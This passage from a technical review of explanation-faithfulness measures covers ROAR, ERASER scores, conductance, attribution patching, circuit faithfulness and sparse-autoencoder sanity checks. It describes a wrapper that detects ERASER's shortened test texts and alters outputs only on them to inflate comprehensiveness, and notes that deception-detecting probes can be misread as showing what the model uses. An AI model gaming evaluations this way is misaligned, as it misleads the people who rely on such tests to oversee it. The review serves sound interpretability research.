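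*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature model and three attributions for one of its outputs. One attribution is best by infidelity, another by sufficiency and the third by comprehensiveness. As in the X-ray example, adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so these differences in ranking don't require an especially odd model.

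### When the test inputs are strange

The toy classifier and a trained network both have a definite score for every combination of features, but many of the network's combinations resemble nothing in its training data. These measures therefore share the problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raised about scrambled pictures, that the score may fall only because the input is strange.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on damaged photographs, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, so the first network probably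 failed more because the damaged photographs were unlike its training data than because they lacked important pixels.

The drop is still a fact about the function, since the network does give worse answers on those pictures, but it isn't good evidence about which pixels the network uses in ordinary photographs.

Researchers have tried less disruptive ways of removing features. Binder and colleagues replaced regions with patches from a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the result closer to real images. Yeh and colleagues suggest removing whole squares, because a single missing pixel can usually be inferred from its neighbours. Both methods can change the scores, and the altered images may still look unlike real ones.

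Strange test inputs also let a developer make an attribution look more faithful without improving it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects the shortened texts used in *ERASER*'s tests and changes the model's output only on those texts. On Evidence Inference, a dataset about clinical trials, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, well above the 0.13 to 0.16 that attention weights, gradients and LIME scored without it. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

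### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues propose ROAR to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. They compute an attribution for every picture in the training and test sets, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the result. They train five networks for each condition because accuracy varies between runs. Since the new networks are trained on damaged pictures, unfamiliarity with the damage should no longer lower their accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels are the informative ones, accuracy should fall further than it does when the same number of random pixels is replaced.

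On three large image datasets, the gradient, IG and Guided Backprop did no better than random. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's attributions over 15 noisy copies of the image, made the results worse. Squaring the attributions before averaging them, or taking their variance across the copies, did far better than random.

Besides requiring a great deal of computing, ROAR has the drawback that it evaluates networks other than the one the attribution was supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. Their demonstration on artificial data shows that the original and retrained models can respond differently to the same removals. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label, and all 16 share a source of noise. They test the worst possible ranking,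 which places the 12 uninformative features first. A linear model's accuracy falls quickly as those features are removed if the model isn't retrained, but holds steady until all 12 are gone if it is.

Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR because it exposes a "completely incorrect" ranking. The ranking is incorrect if it is supposed to describe the data. But a least-squares model generally gives the twelve features non-zero weights because they help it cancel the noise in the other four, so removing them makes its predictions worse. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, so retraining hides a dependence that the original model had.

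*GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, but an auditor needs to know about the deployed network. Suppose that network relies on the hospital token, and ROAR removes the token from every X-ray. The new networks can learn to identify the hospital from the rest of the image, which Zech and colleagues found to be easy, so their accuracy may not fall at all.

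ROAR scores also depend on how smooth the map is. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks retrained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed using IG's ranking. The same was true of Guided Backprop and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks. Grad-CAM, which produces much smoother maps, scored among the best. The paper suggests that smoothness was responsible, and smoothing one of its own finer maps raised that map's score to Grad-CAM's level. Removing pixels according to a smooth map takes out whole regions, which are harder to fill in from neighbouring pixels than scattered gaps are.

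A precise attribution map can score badly on a test that removes the marked pixels and retrains the network, because it is precise. If the map marks exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7, replacing them with grey leaves a grey 7, which the retrained network can classify correctly.

### Incomplete or unreliable?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of these conflicts are not errors of measurement. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but something can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of attributions doesn't come with one. People can read it as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of features that the prediction needs. On this view, faithfulness is a single requirement that everyone has left partly unspecified, and each measure completes it by making three choices:

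- the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model;
- the assessment, meaning what counts as a good response to each alteration;
- the aggregation, meaning how to combine the assessments into one number.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form. Comprehensiveness and a close relative of deletion, for example, use the same assessment (the drop in score) and the same aggregation (the average). They differ only in their comparisons, with comprehensiveness removing one selection of features and the other measure removing a series of increasingly large selections. Infidelity uses a different assessment, the squared error of a forecast. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

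If this is right, there is no single correct measure, and evaluators should choose the specification that suits their purpose, as Shanklin and colleagues attempt for the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants. Shanklin and colleagues also quote a harsher finding from Miró-Nicolau and co-authors, that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They cite Tomsett and co-authors, who applied reliability tests from psychology and found that measures for saliency maps do not capture the same notion of fidelity. Sarpong and Commey add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

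The three-feature classifier supports the first view. Its scores are free of noise and involve no unfamiliar inputs, yet sufficiency and comprehensiveness still disagree, so better measurement would not reconcile them. The finding by Tomsett and co-authors is also roughly what one would expect if the measures captured different properties.

The rigged *ERASER* scores support the second, because comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65 without any change in how the model processed ordinary text. If the claim is about which words the model relies on when it processes ordinary text, that is a measurement failure, however carefully someone chose the claim. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the stand-in for a removed feature is part of the specification or a source of error. Much of the practical trouble comes from that choice, so their framework is more useful for deciding what to measure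 than for deciding whether to believe the result.

It is quite useful for the first purpose. The auditor claims that the classifier ignores the token. The right test is to replace the token with others on the same X-ray and measure how much the score changes in either direction. Of the eight measures, the nearest is prediction gap on unimportant features, which perturbs everything outside the top-ranked set and averages the size of the changes. But averaging is the wrong way to test a claim of independence. If one token in a hundred moves the score by 0.5 and the rest do nothing, the average is 0.005, while the largest change is 0.5. An auditor who uses the largest change instead is testing the classifier directly and barely using the attribution.

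### Training a model for the test

ROAR trains new networks to cope with damaged inputs. One could instead train the deployed model that way from the start, so that the tests apply to the model people use. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs proposed this for language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which defines a faithful attribution by two conditions. *Agreement* requires the attribution to predict the effects of a given set of interventions to within some tolerance. *Validity* requires the model's training to have covered the altered inputs those interventions produce.

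Guide Labs trained its language model, Steerling-8B, to restore randomly chosen words hidden behind a special mask symbol. The model thereby learns to treat the mask as a signal for "no information here", so a tester who masks a word gives it a familiar kind of input. Most language models instead learn to predict the next word, from text without gaps. When Guide Labs later trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, it masked words in users' prompts as well as in the answers so that gaps in a prompt would stay familiar, even though the model only has to produce the answers. The paper credits Madsen and co-authors with an earlier version of this approach, which adds masking when fine-tuning an existing model.

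Most of the results concern how much this reduces performance. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because Steerling-8B also has an unusual architecture and was trained on different data.

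A smaller experiment is more informative about masking itself. During the main training run, Guide Labs gradually raised the typical share of masked words from 20% to 80%, and the model's knowledge and reasoning scores declined. It then continued training from the same point in two ways. The model scored 28.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the share stayed around 80%, and 41.6% when the share was drawn evenly from the whole range. A model therefore needs to train on some heavily masked text for the tests to be valid, but too much lowers its scores.

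The evidence about the attributions themselves is weaker. The paper argues for the validity of its attributions to input words but does not measure agreement, meaning whether they predict what happens when someone masks those words. The four interpretability metrics it reports all evaluate a separate part of the model that represents human-readable concepts.

Steerling-8B's input attributions come from IG, with the mask as the baseline. The paper describes the path from the mask to the word as lying within the model's training distribution, but training included only the two endpoints, masked and unmasked words, and none of the blends in between. This weakens the argument for validity. Masking the word outright and recording the change in output avoids the problem.

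Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would still disagree even if the three-feature classifier had trained on every combination of missing features and kept the same scores. The token would do better on sufficiency and the shadow on comprehensiveness. The auditor would still have to decide whether the claim is that the token can produce a high score or that the classifier needs the token to produce one.

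## The function a network computes and the mechanism that computes it

The measures of faithfulness all compare outputs, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't establish the fifth kind of claim, which is about how the network reaches its answer. An auditor might claim, for example, that the pneumonia classifier first detects which hospital took the X-ray and then adjusts its score. IG can't support this claim, because implementation invariance means that any two networks with the same outputs on every input get the same attributions, however they compute them.

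### Two ways to compute a maximum

Take two new networks, each with one hidden unit:

$$A = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad B = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Network A starts with $x_1$ and adds the amount, if any, by which $x_2$ exceeds it. Network B does the same with the inputs swapped. Both output the larger input, so they compute the same function, $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

Let the input be (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The second coordinate is larger than the first along the line from the baseline to the input, so the gradient is (0, 1) and IG gives (0, 3) for both networks. The Shapley value with the same baseline gives (0.5, 2.5) for both. But the hidden unit has the value 2 in A and 0 in B, and setting it to zero lowers A's output from 3 to 1 while leaving B's at 3.

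Any test that uses only the attributions gets the same numbers from A and B, so it can't tell them apart better than guessing would. A similar conclusion followed from completeness and linearity in the impossibility theorem, but here implementation invariance is enough by itself. Running the model was enough to find out what happens when a feature changes, but A and B give the same output on every input, so telling them apart requires examining their internals.

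The difference between the two networks matters once somebody alters the network or monitors its internal activity, though it doesn't affect a user who only needs the answers. If further training reduces the weight on the hidden unit from 1 to 0.9, A's output at (1, 3) drops to 2.8 and B's doesn't change. An alarm set to sound when the hidden unit exceeds 1 would sound at this input in A but not in B. Similarly, deleting a unit that detects the hospital might fix a classifier that identifies the hospital in a separate step, but it would do little for one that adds up hundreds of small cues.

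### Should an attribution depend on the implementation?

The usual defence of the axiom is that implementation details are accidental. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network often has more weights than its function requires, so training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function. They think these differences shouldn't affect attributions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends IG to interactions between features, similarly argues that without the axiom, scores may reflect unimportant aspects of the model's structure instead of its decisions.

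This defence is strong for claims about the function. If a method gives different answers for A and B about how the output would respond to a change in $x_1$, at least one answer must be wrong. But whether a structural detail matters depends on the claim, and claims about mechanism are about the structure itself.

LRP, which passes credit back through the layers, breaks the axiom, so one might hope that it reveals the mechanism. Its basic rule is

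$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the credit of unit $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to it, its value times the connecting weight. On the max example this basic rule gives (0, 3) for both networks, as IG does. A common variant, the $z^+$ rule, keeps only the positive contributions. In A, the output of 3 is the sum of 1, directly from $x_1$, and 2 from the hidden unit. The hidden unit receives 3 from $x_2$ and −1 from $x_1$, so under the $z^+$ rule all of its credit goes to $x_2$. The attributions are (1, 2) for A and (0, 3) for B.

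A method's attributions can depend on a network's implementation without identifying it. The numbers for A match the two terms it adds together, but they aren't enough to recover the mechanism, because the linear model $x_1 + \tfrac23 x_2$ also gets (1, 2) at this input and has no hidden units.

The same sensitivity can produce plain errors. Suppose a network outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and someone rewrites it as $x_1 + 9x_2 - 9x_2$, with a separate hidden unit for each term. The function is the same, but at (1, 1) the positive contributions are now 1 and 9, so the $z^+$ rule gives 90% of the credit to a feature that has no effect. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) took an image network in which parts of the picture could not affect the class score and inserted a layer whose extra contributions cancelled out. Almost all the credit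 then went to the disconnected parts. Sarpong and Commey note that LRP satisfies completeness by construction while some of its rules violate dummy, and these examples show how both can be true. An auditor who used such a rule could not infer from a non-zero attribution that the output depends on the feature, which is the one firm inference that IG permits.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have a further problem because they multiply internal values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) considers the product $x_1x_2x_3$. If a rule splits the credit for each multiplication equally, the three features get a quarter, a quarter and a half when the product is computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but a half, a quarter and a quarter when it is computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$. IG with a zero baseline gives each feature a third in both cases. The order of multiplication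 is in a sense part of the mechanism, but probably not a part that anyone wants an attribution to reflect.

A method must therefore break the axiom to tell mechanisms apart, but breaking it is far from enough. Attributions to the inputs also don't show what happens between input and output, and attributing to the network's internal parts is a more promising approach.

### Credit for hidden units

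Cut a network at one of its layers, so that $F(x) = G(H(x))$. The lower half $H$ turns the input into the values of the hidden units, $h_1, \dots, h_m$, and the upper half $G$ turns those values into the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use the chain rule to split IG according to which hidden unit the effect passes through. The part of feature $i$'s attribution that flows through unit $j$ is

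$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

with both derivatives taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Adding this up over the features gives the unit's *conductance*.

IG attributes zero to $x_1$ in both networks, but the hidden unit's conductance is 2 in network A and zero in network B. In network A, the path through the hidden unit carries 3 from $x_2$ and −1 from $x_1$. The direct connection carries 1 from $x_1$, so the two contributions from $x_1$ cancel. In network B, the hidden unit is off along the whole line, so IG's attribution to $x_1$ is zero.

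*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that conductance is itself a path method, applied to the upper half of the network. As the input moves along its straight line, the hidden units trace a curve of their own, and conductance integrates along that curve:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

This settles which of the axioms carry over.

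| Axiom | What becomes of it for hidden units |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Holds for each layer separately: its units share the whole change in output, so adding up two layers counts the change twice |
| Linearity | Holds: if the output is $a h_1 + b h_2$, the units get $a$ and $b$ times their changes from the baseline |
| Dummy | Holds: a unit gets zero if the output never depends on it, or if no input ever changes it |
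| Implementation invariance | Holds within each half: conductance depends on the functions $H$ and $G$, but not on how the network computes either one |
| Sensitivity | Can fail, because hidden units may rise and fall again along the path |
| Uniqueness | Dhamdhere and colleagues offer no such theorem |

Sensitivity fails because of the detour from the earlier counterexample, in which a feature ended at its baseline value and still received all the credit. The detour was artificial for inputs, since nobody has to choose such a path, but the network determines the path that hidden units follow.

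Implementation invariance now applies to $H$ and $G$ separately rather than to the whole network. Conductance distinguishes A from B because their hidden units differ, but it does not depend on how the network computes $H$ or $G$. If splitting the network at one layer is too coarse, the researcher has to split it at more places.

A non-zero conductance proves that the upper half responds to the unit at some point between baseline and input. As with features, this may happen only on blended inputs that nobody will ever submit. Zero conductance at one input does not prove that the network never uses the unit. Network B's hidden unit has zero conductance at (1, 3), but without it the network would output 1 instead of 3 at (3, 1).

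Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network with 5,484 filters (groups of units that detect one pattern across the picture). For each of 100 photographs, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded the drop in the class score. The drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with a simpler score, the filter's value times its gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the simpler score's advantage an artefact, since removing a single filter is much like measuring a gradient. That is fair if the aim is to divide up the prediction, but the simpler score is better for predicting what removing one filter does. Conductance was good at finding small sets of filters that mattered together, as switching off an average of 3.7 of them was enough to change the network's answer.

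The method can also connect hidden units to a region of the picture. For a photograph of two traffic lights, Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the filters in one layer by how much of the credit for the right-hand light passed through them, then removed the top 1%. The classifier's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and IG's highlights moved to the left-hand light. The removed filters carried the credit for the right-hand light, but the classifier could recognise the photograph without them.

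### Estimating an intervention

Language-model researchers usually ask more directly how the output would change if one part of the model had a different value. They answer this with *activation patching*. They run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and on a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet". Then they run the clean prompt again with one internal value copied in from the corrupted run, and measure how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" falls.

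This is a real intervention, but a slow one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections, or edges, between the components of GPT-2 Small, and testing each of them takes a separate run. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together. If a component $u$ has the value $z_u$ in the clean run and $z'_u$ in the corrupted run, a first-order estimate of the change in the loss $L$ (the quantity that rises as the model does worse) is

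$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\nabla L.$$

This is the size of the change multiplied by the slope at the clean input. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses the slope at the input of the component that receives the signal. Scoring every edge takes two forward runs and one backward run.

The formula multiplies the gradient by the change from baseline, the same product that gave 105,000 and 10,000 for the investor. Like the plain gradient, it gives zero wherever the output has levelled off. Hanna and colleagues therefore borrow from IG. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the gradient at the clean prompt with its average over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts, and five blends were enough.

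Three small networks show what this gains and loses. In each, the clean input is $x = 1$ and the corrupted input is $x = 0$. The table gives the drop in output credited to the hidden unit $h_1$. The first network comes from Dhamdhere and colleagues, who print "max" although their numbers are correct only for "min".

| Hidden units | Output | Actual patching | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | Conductance |
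|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 = 2x$ | $\min(h_1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1 = h_2 = x$ | $h_1h_2$ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| $h_1 = x^2$ | $h_1^2$ | 1 | 2 | ⅔ | 1 |

Averaging fully corrects the estimate in the first network but makes it worse in the second, because blending the inputs also lowers $h_2$, whereas patching $h_1$ leaves $h_2$ unchanged. Patching either unit in the second network removes the whole output, so the two effects add up to 2 although the output falls by only 1. No complete method can reproduce effects like these. EAP-IG is not complete either in the third network, because it multiplies an average slope by a total change even though the hidden unit changes unevenly. It uses most of IG's formula but reliably satisfies only the weaker axioms, such as giving zero to a component that has no influence.

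Moving a single unit gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, and intervening on nothing else, would instead make the integral equal the patching effect exactly, by the same calculation that proves completeness. But this would need a separate set of runs for each unit, which attribution patching was supposed to avoid.

The averaged version does better in tests on real models. Researchers use the scores to pick out a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections thought to produce one behaviour. Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six simple language tasks in GPT-2 Small, and those from EAP-IG were always at least as faithful as those from EAP. Circuits based on actual patching were sometimes better than both. They also found that a circuit can share most of its components with one found by hand and still be unfaithful.

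Researchers often measure the effect of patching by the KL divergence, which is zero when two output distributions are identical and grows as they separate. At the clean prompt the divergence is at its minimum, so its slope is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG's averaging also avoids this problem. The method then optimises the same quantity that people later use to judge the circuit, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes as an advantage. This helps the circuit score well, but it makes the score weaker as independent evidence.

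*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists these unsolved problems: capturing effects beyond the first order, intervening without pushing the model into states that never occur in training, and separating true causes from compensation, where other components make up for a removed component.

### Attribution graphs

A score for each component doesn't show how the components work together. In an *attribution graph*, points represent the units active for one prompt, and arrows represent the credit that passes between them. For network A at (1, 3), the graph would have an arrow of 3 from $x_2$ to the hidden unit, one of −1 from $x_1$ to the hidden unit, and one of 1 from $x_1$ directly to the output. For B, it would have a single arrow of 3 from $x_2$ to the output.

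Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe how this works in a language model. The arrow from unit $s$ to unit $t$ has the weight

$$\frac{\text{attribution of } t\text{'s value to } s}{\text{value of } t}\;\times\;\text{attribution of the output to } t,$$

which is the share of $t$'s credit that it owes to $s$. Earlier work by Ameisen and co-authors first replaced parts of the model with transcoders, trained substitutes whose units are meant to be easier to interpret. A substitute is only an approximation, so some of the credit ends up in error terms that nobody can read. Arora and colleagues draw the graph with the model's own neurons.

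The attribution method RelP is related to LRP. It leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but when it passes credit back, it treats certain internal quantities as constants, including the attention weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. Where the model multiplies two values, each gets half the credit. The attributions therefore depend on how the calculation is written, as they do for $x_1x_2x_3$.

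RelP nevertheless beat IG in almost every comparison. Arora and colleagues used both methods to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They tested each set of neurons by replacing all the other neurons' values with averages and checking whether the behaviour survived. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. RelP also needed one backward pass, while IG used ten. These results are the best practical argument for a method that breaks implementation invariance, but they don't show that breaking the axiom caused the improvement. They also cite evidence that IG is noisy in deep networks, and freezing the attention weights might remove some of that noise.

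The graphs can suggest a verbal description of how the model reaches an answer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then scaled each group's activity up or down, which changed the top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron in the "say a capital" group changed the answer from the capital to the state.

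The interventions are good evidence that the groups do roughly what their labels suggest. The graph was used only to choose where to intervene. The analysis also involved a fair amount of human choice, in keeping 23 of 257 neurons and in setting each group's strength between −4 and 4 times its normal activity, so the six-step account is more a summary than a complete mechanism.

### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

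Faithfulness has a particular meaning for circuits. Researchers run the model on clean prompts while replacing every signal outside the circuit, and check whether the behaviour survives. If $b$ is the whole model's performance on clean prompts, $b'$ its performance on corrupted ones and $m$ the circuit's, Hanna and colleagues use

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. In network B, with (0, 0) as the corrupted input, the direct connection from $x_2$ scores 1 at (1, 3) without the hidden unit. That connection alone would describe the network poorly at (3, 1), so a circuit's score holds only for the inputs used to test it.

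Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness scores rank the better of two equal-sized circuits higher. The faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's output distribution was to the model's, using KL divergence. They judged which circuit was better by a behavioural test, usually how often each gave the model's own answer on 100 new prompts. They counted a pair as misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the behavioural test.

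They ran four methods for finding circuits on four tasks in small language models. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which removes connections one by one) and Edge-SP (which learns which connections to keep). The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs for three ways of replacing the outside signals. The last column gives the average loss on the yardstick, in percentage points, among pairs misranked when the replacement signals came from another prompt.

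| Method | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 1.96 |

When signals were replaced with those from another prompt, the mildest replacement, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. When they were replaced with zeros, the score was often not much better than chance.

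The losses in the last column are small. One point is one prompt in a hundred, so chance probably explains some of these reversals. EAP-IG's high rate may partly reflect its success, because circuits that are all nearly perfect are hard to rank. On two of the four tasks, its circuits averaged 98% and 99.7% on the yardstick.

The results are more worrying in models built to contain a known mechanism. In one of these, when zeros replaced the signals from outside the circuit, an altered circuit scored higher than the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, even though the higher-scoring altered circuits did 61 points worse on average. When signals from another prompt were used instead, this happened in 1.1% of comparisons and the loss was negligible. Reports of a circuit's faithfulness should therefore state what replaced the rest of the network. The same models also further support averaging the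 slope. On one task, EAP's circuits matched the model's answers 26% of the time, while EAP-IG's matched them every time.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit take inputs from the parts outside, so replacing the outside signals changes how the circuit behaves. To test this, they selected 100 persistent misrankings and restored randomly chosen sets of the original signals, with up to 50 attempts per pair. In 96 cases they found a set that reversed the wrong preference, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough.

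This shows that the ranking can depend on a few outside signals. It is weaker evidence about which circuit is right, because the measure used to judge the circuits is also an intervention. Geng and colleagues measured each circuit's answers with the rest of the network running on signals from another prompt. In half of the 100 cases, the faithfulness score used the same kind of replacement. Distortion affected both measures in those cases, so their disagreement must come from what they compare. One compares whole distributions and the other compares single answers. It would also help to know how often the same search can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues claim only to have found a failure to track behaviour, and they note that a circuit can match the behaviour without being the mechanism.

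### Explaining a probe instead of the model

In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study of GPT-2 Small, attribution methods agreed much more closely with one another than with the measured effects of interventions. This illustrates a different gap, because the attributions explained a probe's output, while the interventions measured the language model's preference between two words.

In the notation used for conductance, the probe and the model share the lower half $H$ but have different upper halves. Suppose two hidden features are always equal, and the probe depends only on the first while the model depends only on the second. The probe will predict perfectly, every sensible method will give the first feature all the credit, and changing that feature won't affect the model's output. The attributions would be right about the probe, so poor agreement with the interventions doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes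 the function it explains. To test that, one would have to attribute the model's own preference and then intervene on the same quantity. The warning for safety work is still serious, because people often train a probe to detect something like deception and then speak about the features it uses as if the model used them.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested sentences in which they knew the cause of a change. They added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one emotional word from another, and checked whether the attributions identified the features whose activity had changed. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Whatever the reason, a lack of attribution is not good evidence that nothing inside the model changed.

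### Whose units are they?

Xie and Al-Moubayed's features came from a sparse autoencoder, now a common way to prepare a language model for attribution. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Each autoencoder feature is instead a direction in the layer's activity, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

The axioms hold for any such list, which is a weakness here. Suppose the output is $h_1$ and the hidden units are (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, so the attributions are (1, 0). We could equally well describe the layer by the sum and difference of the two units, 4 and −2. The output is half of their total, so the attributions become 2 and −1. Both sets of attributions satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy, but only the first makes it obvious that the network ignores $h_2$.

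Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders find the right directions. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of them, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for 71% of the variance in the data, so an autoencoder can reconstruct data well while getting most of the directions wrong.

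Nobody knows the true directions in real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with ones whose training they had restricted. In the mildest version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives their main scores, where higher is better.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
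| Describing features in words | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept in single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random versions nearly matched the trained ones, and did slightly better at editing. If features that had to stay near random directions can get convincing descriptions, then a convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that the model uses it.

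Training still has a lot of freedom in choosing these directions, however. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point gets 64% of its squared length from that starting point, which leaves up to 36% for training to choose in a space with 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, although performance at finding a concept in single features hardly dropped. They present the results as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. An auditor who wants to rely on an attribution to such a feature could reasonably ask for the same comparison. Using the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues do, avoids the question of whether training found the right list of features, though it doesn't guarantee that each neuron stands for one thing.

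Even with the right units and perfect interventions, there may be no single mechanism to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the network's internal activity under intervention.

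In the max example, suppose a network runs A and B side by side on positive numbers and outputs the larger result. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, because the other still computes the maximum. Each half alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, so "the network computes the maximum by starting from $x_1$" and "by starting from $x_2$" both pass the test. Similarly, an auditor who removes the half of a classifier that computes the hospital and sees no change in the scores would be wrong to conclude that the classifier has no such step.

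It may be easier to tell whether two models share a mechanism than to identify the mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers an algorithm that estimates whether they do without identifying it, and demonstrates the algorithm on toy and pre-trained language models. Such an estimate could help a hospital that has just retrained its classifier judge whether earlier findings about the classifier's internals still apply.

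## Can attributions reveal a cue nobody has named?

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on the hospital token can swap the token and compare the scores, without an attribution. Attributions would be more useful if they exposed cues that nobody had thought to test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, say that people inspect heatmaps to find such cues, because a developer can't anticipate every artefact in a dataset.

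A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. An auditor who already suspects a particular cue can confirm it by checking whether the attribution map highlights it. Discovering a cue without a candidate is a different task, because the auditor has to notice from the maps that something is wrong and then work out what. The impossibility theorem rules out a general guarantee that complete and linear methods can tell whether a model responds to a spurious feature near the input. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how well the methods work on ordinary networks.

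### Planting the answer

Nobody knows every cue that a network trained on real X-rays uses, so its attribution maps can't be checked against a complete list. Researchers therefore plant a cue in the training data, check that the network relies on it, and see whether the attributions point to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

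To measure reliance, they took images that a network did not assign to the cue's class $j$, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\bigl(\text{prediction with the cue} = j \mid \text{prediction without it} \neq j\bigr).$$

A network counted as reliant if it scored above 0.85 for a planted cue, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Anyone who can name the cue and add it to an image can compute this score without an attribution.

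The experiment covered the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and Guided Backprop, and used structural similarity to compare maps in three ways:

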